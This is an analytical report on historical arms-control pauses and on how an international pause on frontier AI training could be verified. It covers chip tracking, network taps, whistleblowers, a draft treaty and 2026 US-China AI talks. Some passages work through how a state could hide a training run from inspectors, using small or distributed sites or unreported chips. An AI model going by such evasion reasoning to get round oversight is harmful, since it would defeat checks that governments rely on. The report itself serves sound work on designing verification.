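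The Soviet Union gained less from cheating than the size of its biological weapons programme suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence that it could have delivered the weapons to the United States beyond Alaska, although Europe and China were within reach. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that kept to an AI pause while its rival secretly built a superintelligence might have no such protection.

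After the 1969 announcement and until mid-1971, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that these messages had not influenced the Soviet decision to cheat.

### Pauses by scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes them as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that copies itself in bacteria, and combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*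 reports that scientists everywhere observed the pause. Scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work with precautions.

Competition continued during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. One of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. James Watson had helped call for the pause but came to regret it, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his campaign against regulation.

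In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. *Pathogen Security* explains that they applied to every institution that received federal money for this research, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Even so, in 1977, when several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, one in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the Institutes had not yet certified.

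Influenza researchers paused some of their work in 2012. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year.

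In January 2013 the same researchers and one more announced that they would resume their bird flu research, but only in countries with clear safety rules. The United States, the largest funder, did not yet have such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The American government issued them a month later. Several scientists from China signed the announcement (Kiselev, Mettenleiter and colleagues, 2013).

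The people who wanted to do the research had decided when it was safe to continue. Karpf raises a similar objection to letting AI companies write their own rules. MDedge quotes one of the team leaders as saying that all 40 thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while an editorial in *Nature* criticized the debate as too narrow. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding a wider range of experiments with dangerous viruses. That pause lasted until December 2017, with exceptions for urgent work. It did not cover privately funded research, and private money funds most frontier AI development.

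### Why some agreements lasted longer

| Agreement | Who agreed | What others could observe | What cheating could gain | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but not France | Atmospheric explosions, but not preparations | A head start of several months | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing; partial treaty in 1963 |
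| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five naval powers | Large ships under construction, but not their exact size | Little, because ships took years to build | About 14 years | Japan left after giving notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All countries that joined | Very little | A secret arsenal | The Soviet Union never complied | Still in force, without inspections |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Biologists worldwide, informally | Published results | Being first to a discovery | About seven months | Safety guidelines replaced it |
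| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Published results | Being first to a discovery | One year | The researchers ended it |

In the nuclear and naval cases, each side could see the activity that mattered most. Both agreements ended when a government openly decided to leave, not because of secret violations. Better detection would not have kept Japan in the naval treaty. It might have warned the United States earlier of the Soviet tests, but only if it had covered preparations for them. An AI agreement would therefore also need to limit what a country could gain in the first months after leaving.

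The scientists' pauses probably worked because they were short and narrow, and because biologists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would reveal that they had broken the pause. An AI company can sell access to a model without explaining how the model was trained, and has far more money at stake.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet countries seldom agree to avoid them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch any cheating. Their explanation is that such inspectors would also learn things that could help their own country win a war.

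In their model, one country could secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The monitoring country detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one becomes obvious. The agreement is worth at most *S* to the country that might cheat, which loses this when the other side finds out. Success is worth *G* more to it than being caught without new weapons. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the country keeps the agreement when

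[λ + (1 − λ)τ]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If λ is 0.1, a detection rate of one third is enough. If λ is 0.2, so that cheating can succeed sooner, the rate has to be seven eighths. If AI systems speed up AI research, the later countries sign an agreement, the better its inspection will need to be.

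Inspection also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring country learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would do better to attack, or to start arming itself, than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the inspection needed to deter cheating is below this limit. If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying, the model implies that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

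Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. He had reason to worry about the inspections, since the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

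Countries may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces, fearing that they would reveal what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors out. If China refused to open its data centres, it might be hiding a forbidden training run or how few chips it had.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors limited access, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent for AI would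 confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model without exposing its other models or customers' data.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but a few expensive arms races cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreement.

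### Telling civil from military use

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

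| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits possible with little or no inspection: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. They found only one agreement in the category least favourable to arms control, the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear power stations and bomb programmes can use the same fuel plants, but countries accept inspectors at these plants because inspections reveal little about the rest of their armed forces.

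The two studies give different explanations for why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that satellites could already find Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s, but military missiles and space rockets looked much the same. By the end of the decade, the missiles were easier to distinguish because they were in underground silos, while space rockets were still on launch pads. Both changes probably helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make an AI agreement easier to check by requiring companies to keep frontier training in separate buildings.

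### How well the comparison fits AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category, because military and civil systems may differ only in their code, and inspectors who read that code might learn secrets about many weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate how countries use such technologies instead of which ones they have. For anyone who fears losing control of AI, the weakness of this approach is that governments would act only after the damage.

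Their own method gives a reason to doubt the prediction. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, because countries gain little from limiting them. Yet they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. Countries that feared a catastrophe would have much more to gain from limiting AI.

A pause would also avoid part of the problem because it would apply to all frontier training, civil or military, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that in the 1920s and 1930s the great powers could similarly have limited motorised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The ban would have been easy to check but far too expensive. A pause in training would cost less, since people could keep using existing models, but they would have to wait for any benefits of better ones.

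The data centres that train frontier models are like battleships in that they are huge, slow to build and visible from space. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers with an old one, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a small, ordinary-looking data centre could eventually train a dangerous model, checking compliance with an AI agreement would be more like looking for Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, than counting battleships.

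AI is also easier to copy than the technology in any of the five cases. A spy who stole a battleship's plans still needed a shipyard to build it, but a thief with a model's parameters needs only enough chips to run it. Inspectors in a data centre would therefore pose a greater security risk than inspectors in a shipyard did, unless they could work without access to the model.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

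People remember these five cases because they were dramatic or unusual, so they are not a random sample of attempts at restraint. Some successes attract little attention, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases on the continent and allowed inspections anywhere. Hardly anyone has had reason to write about violations of it. Failures can also stay hidden, and without defectors, historians might still believe the Soviet Union had kept its promise on biological weapons.

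Countries also choose which agreements to sign. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The Washington treaty required somewhat more, since its members scrapped ships, but Britain would have struggled to pay for a naval race. High compliance with past treaties would therefore be poor evidence that companies and governments would comply with a pause that required them to give up something they badly wanted.

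An article in War on the Rocks looks beyond the familiar American and Russian agreements and finds that countries can reach agreements even when relations are tense. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leader or social unrest at home can also create enough uncertainty to make an agreement between enemies possible. Neither finding shows how likely an AI agreement is to be reached and kept, because nobody has a full list of the agreements that governments considered and abandoned, or of the violations that nobody discovered.

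## Technical studies of how a pause could be verified

An agreement to pause can work even if some violations go undetected, as long as governments expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain. Researchers have studied how likely detection must be to deter cheating, and which checks on chips, data centres and people could make detection that likely.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a country gains *G* by cheating if nobody notices, compared with keeping the agreement, and loses *P* if the others find out. If they find out with probability *d*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*. The country does better to comply when

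*d* > *G*/(*G* + *P*).

The chance of detection must be above one half if *G* equals *P*, and above nine tenths if *G* is nine times *P*. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* takes a similar condition from cryptography and concludes that several imperfect checks may be enough, because a country that needs to look compliant fails the first time somebody notices an attempt, while an open attacker can keep trying.

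The invented payoffs from the earlier two-country race give values for *G* and *P*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint pause was worth 70 to each country, racing alone 80 and a race between both 28. A country that races in secret gains 10 (*G*) if nobody notices and loses 42 (*P*) if its rival finds out and races too, so a 19% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the joint pause is worth only 50, the required chance rises to 58%. In the assurance game, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause, so *G* is negative and inspection is needed only to reassure each country that the other is not racing.

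Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. A short breakout time raises *G* because the others have little time to stop the cheat. It also lowers *P*, since punishment may come too late to matter, and gives monitors less time to notice. If monitors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have an 89% chance of finding one that takes ten months but only a 49% chance of finding one that takes three. When *G* equals *P*, the same monitoring would deter the slow project but not the fast one.

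Inspectors and cheats also react to each other. Mathematicians began studying this in the 1960s with Cold War arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early model in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. The other side can count the visits, so it can cheat safely after the last one. Inspectors of an AI pause would therefore need to be able to return at any time.

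False alarms can weaken deterrence too. Cankaya expects a monitoring system to screen millions of computing tasks a day, so even if only one harmless task in a million set off an alarm, there would be a false alarm on most days. A party that was cheating could then dismiss a real alarm as another malfunction, and a rival that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, a temporary halt at the data centre and partial penalties.

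### The size of a hidden training run

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get useful work out of 40% of that capacity. At that rate, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 289 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 14 megawatts. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and need 140 megawatts.

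Both versions use the same amount of energy, so the cheat has to choose between a large site and a long wait. Monitors with a 20% chance each month of finding the smaller site would have an 88% chance of finding it before the run ended. The larger site would train for only one month, so monitors would need an 88% chance of finding it in that month to do as well. That may be possible, because satellites can easily photograph sites as large as Horinger. The smaller site would use 14 megawatts, which is less than a thousandth of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues counted in China and no more than many factories use. Monitors would probably notice the purchase of 10,000 advanced chips more easily than the electricity use.

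An open breach at a known data centre could be much faster than a secret one elsewhere. Inspectors would notice immediately if a government expelled them and started a forbidden run, but they might have little time to respond. Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could finish the run in 36 days. Colossus 2, with 14 times the capacity, could finish in less than three days if all its chips worked together as efficiently. One run would not necessarily give a country a decisive advantage, since developers also need time for later stages of training and testing.

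### Counting the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early verification design that later studies build on. In this design, inspectors track who owns the specialised chips, the chips record what they do, and developers keep a log that explains those records.

Tracking who owns the chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour following chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can work together on one training run. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later,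 chips could report their locations by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, but this method needs better protection against tampering.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used a tenth of a company's chips, a sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it used a hundredth, inspectors would need to sample 230 for the same chance. Shavit's formula also accounts for chips that have not yet recorded anything incriminating. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year from a company that owned 100,000. For a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, they would need to check more than 24,000.

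Shavit also estimated that watching ten million chips around the world for training runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. They would catch a run within 30 days of its end, which might be too late if the new model was dangerous. They could catch runs earlier by looking for ones that had reached a fraction of 10²⁵ operations, but halving the size of the run they look for roughly doubles the number of inspections.

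The main weakness is chips that inspectors don't know about. Smugglers already get restricted chips into China, and hundreds of thousands of chips had left the factory by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's design requires. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that a country can show inspectors that a particular data centre obeys the rules, but has no comparable way to show that it isn't hiding another one.

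### Checking what the chips are doing

In Shavit's design, a chip saves part of the model in its memory at random moments, along with a hash, a short code that identifies what was saved. The developer keeps a log of the training data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip can ask for the matching log and check whether that training would have produced that model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors need a test that uses less computing and that a forged log would fail, a problem Shavit left open.

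Chips would also have to keep accurate records even when controlled by a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to evaluate models confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, so the feature may be secure enough for cooperating companies but not yet for rival states.

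Another approach puts the monitoring equipment outside the chips, so neither country has to trust the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. In the system Cankaya outlines, the other country receives only hashes of the traffic. It can later pick some hashes at random and require the data centre's owner to put the original data into a sealed facility. Computers there repeat the work, check that it matches the hashes and report only what the two countries agreed to disclose.

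Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The system would still need cameras, inspections and perhaps guards, because nobody can yet make equipment fully tamper-proof against a capable state. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* acknowledges that the design covers only known data centres and calls for political solutions to secret ones.

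Engineers had begun testing parts of such systems by 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which uses network taps and repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing a system on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the system and publishes the results, including failures. That independence makes Lucid's test more informative than a company's own demonstration. But a rack holds dozens of chips, so neither project can show that the methods would work in a data centre with 100,000.

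Scher and Thiergart considered a simpler method promising, in which inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs normally need these connections to be fast, but models can answer users while exchanging little data between groups. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of this kind would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning needs much less communication.

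### Inspectors, informants and spies

The simplest checks rely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them inside AI companies and data centres, where they could question staff and examine equipment and research projects. The inspectors would have more power than the embedded evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit, because a government could act on what they found.

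Most of these measures have precedents. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right. It may not deter anyone if governments are too cautious to use it.

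Whistleblowers could reveal secret sites to inspectors. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers from other countries might also need asylum for themselves and their families. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. The real chance could be much lower in a project as secretive as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

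Governments can also monitor each other without permission, using satellites, informants and intercepted communications. American and Soviet arms treaties prohibited interference with such monitoring. But the obvious signs of AI research are limited to chips and data centres. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that once governments have identified a data centre, an agreement could require its owners to produce logs of what the chips did. Only someone with access could check the logs.

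### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues group methods of verifying a pause into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They interviewed 18 experts and found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, although much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

Each layer has to detect several kinds of violation: false reports by owners about their computing, reported work that breaks the rules, unreported uses of known data centres, and hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so whether the deterrence condition is met depends on the lowest chance of detection. A system with a 99% chance of catching false reports and a 60% chance of finding hidden sites offers only 60% protection.

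Using several checks for the same violation can make detection much more likely. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation have a combined chance of 87.5%. But if any method a government uses to evade one check also defeats the other two, the combined chance remains 50%. Technical checks and whistleblowers are useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

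| Method | How ready it is | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Usable now | Inspectors inside every site |
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness | None from the other government |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness | Safe channels and permission to question staff |
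| Restricting connections between chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment, but may miss some training | Physical access, without access to code |
| Network taps and sealed facilities | Prototypes in 2026 | Equipment on every cable, with guards and inspections |
| Records kept by the chips | Needs more research and possibly new chips | Cooperation from chipmakers and inspection of samples |

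Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. That makes verification partly a political problem, because inspectors with more access also learn more secrets. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that governments that agreed to stop training today would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better verification tools would let them switch the data centres back on for permitted work. If that is right, immature technology makes a pause more expensive but not impossible.

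### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combine many of these checks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.

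The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict enough to ban another training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Other proposals set different limits. One, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would reserve runs above 10²³ operations for an international laboratory and ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵.

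They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025, that many chips cost about $500,000. At 40% use, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. An owner at the chip limit could carry out a small training run without permission but could hardly complete a banned one alone.

The treaty would try to keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. These penalties are meant to raise *P*, but the plan requires governments to believe that their rivals would impose them, even on the United States or China.

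Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time may be too short if existing chips stay in use. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more, but people would lose many of the benefits of existing AI. The draft keeps the chips and relies on monitoring and quick enforcement instead. Enforcement might have to come within three days, the time a run on Colossus 2 could take, unless inspectors can disable chips as well as watch them.

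The draft also acknowledges other drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and the risk that inspections will leak secrets. According to the draft, a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. The draft proposes a halt that could last for decades.

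### Why a compute limit weakens over time

A limit on computing power works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in just over four, when developers could train it without breaking the limit. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit to about 10²² operations after four years, a size of training run that the draft treaty now leaves unmonitored.

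After two years of better algorithms, 10,000 H100s could produce the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model in 32 days instead of 289. Newer chips add to the problem, since the same run would take 11 days on chips three times as fast. Algorithms can also improve in jumps, and inspectors might get no warning of the next one. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

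Distributed training, in which chips at different sites work on the same model, reduces the need for large data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the larger site in the concealment example, and each would need only about 7 megawatts. Training would still need the same number of chips, which supports their preference for tracking chips.

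To slow the improvement in algorithms, a treaty would have to restrict research, which is much harder to observe. Scher (2026) reports that about half of the new techniques used in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could find every group of chips that small. It helps inspectors that many ideas fail at larger scale after working in small experiments, so researchers need more chips to test them properly. It also helps that probably only tens of thousands of people can do this work.

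Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would extend the four years before a model escaped the limit to about 42. Progress would probably slow less, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If speed followed the square root of effort, the rule that fits Parrack's estimate for computing power, the period would be about 13 years. Either would be a large gain for a treaty, but both depend on Scher's guess and on governments enforcing the ban in their own laboratories.

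AI systems that do research could undermine this plan. They are easy to copy, and a project that uses them doesn't need hundreds of employees, any of whom might talk. In the earlier example, replacing 180 of the 200 people with AI would reduce the chance of exposure in a year from 87% to 18%. However, Scher points out that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This helps only if inspectors know where the systems are, so a treaty would be easier to verify if governments agreed to it before AI could do most of the research.

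Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a fixed level of AI out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand new models and prepare defences. Scher and colleagues hope that limits on research can extend that time to decades. The evidence so far better supports confidence in a pause of a few years, because a longer pause would depend increasingly on detecting forbidden research.

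### Why pacing may be harder to check

A rule that a data centre must be switched off is the easiest to verify, because almost any power use inside is suspicious. If people may keep using existing models, inspectors have to distinguish that use from training. Under pacing, some training is legal, so inspectors also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden progress.

Small errors in verification matter if chips keep running during a pause. If inspectors couldn't account for 5% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, that would come to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations over a year, more than 60 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. Cankaya therefore thinks verification requires evidence about each task, not just measurements of a data centre's total computing or the share that goes to training.

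Pacing proposals require different kinds of evidence. One example, from Amodo, is evidence that training follows agreed code and data, which engineers could in principle check by repeating parts of the training. A rule that abilities may advance only when safety has kept up would be much harder to verify, given Lifland's objection that the science of risk assessment is too immature. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each country can check.

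But countries may be less tempted to cheat under pacing, because they can still make progress legally. Suppose companies may use 15% of their compute for capability research, as Larsen and Dean propose, and one company secretly uses 20%. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 15% faster, giving it about two extra months of progress in a year. A country that secretly trained models while its rivals had stopped completely could gain a whole year. A lower chance of detection can therefore be enough to deter cheating under pacing, if other countries would punish both violations equally. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, though, two extra months could matter much more.

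## Negotiations between the United States and China

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had offered to limit its own frontier development. Their officials' statements do not rule out a joint limit, though each side would want something the other has so far refused to give.

### The September summit

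American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Talks resumed under Donald Trump. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

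The White House's fact sheet on that visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, while researchers use it to mean vastly superhuman AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

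Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That rule might not have required the United States to report the most important AI incident of the year, the one involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July, because the agents did little damage.

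The nuclear notification convention, by contrast, specifies which accidents governments must report and what information they must provide. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Governments can add such criteria later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on which nuclear accidents to report to each other until 1971.

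A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit may help here too, because the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

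### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. The first requires humans to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the second requires only that no "major military operation" start without a human. The second is much weaker, since it could let drones choose their own targets once a person had launched the operation.

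Chinese officials did not confirm either version in their account of the meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but contains nothing about military decisions. After the Lima meeting, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons. The difference doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but it would be hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has announced.

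| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September, with the next session by November | Agreed in September, with the next session in November |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control |
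| Limit on frontier development | None | None |

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his interview after the meeting nor Xinhua's report mentions a session. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session, though it lasted an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan.

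Even if both governments keep all these promises, they can build more capable models as fast as they like. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as including no commitment to slow development. The military agreement limits how armed forces use AI, and it probably requires little that either president didn't already want, since neither gains by letting software start a war.

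### What American officials have ruled out

American officials say they want to stay ahead of China in AI. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, objects to international rules on principle. He wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, in a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump likewise opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation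 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

None of this strictly excludes a limit that two countries set and check between themselves. Cold War arms treaties worked that way, and American presidents did not consider them global governance. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is a bigger obstacle, because it would also apply to a bilateral limit.

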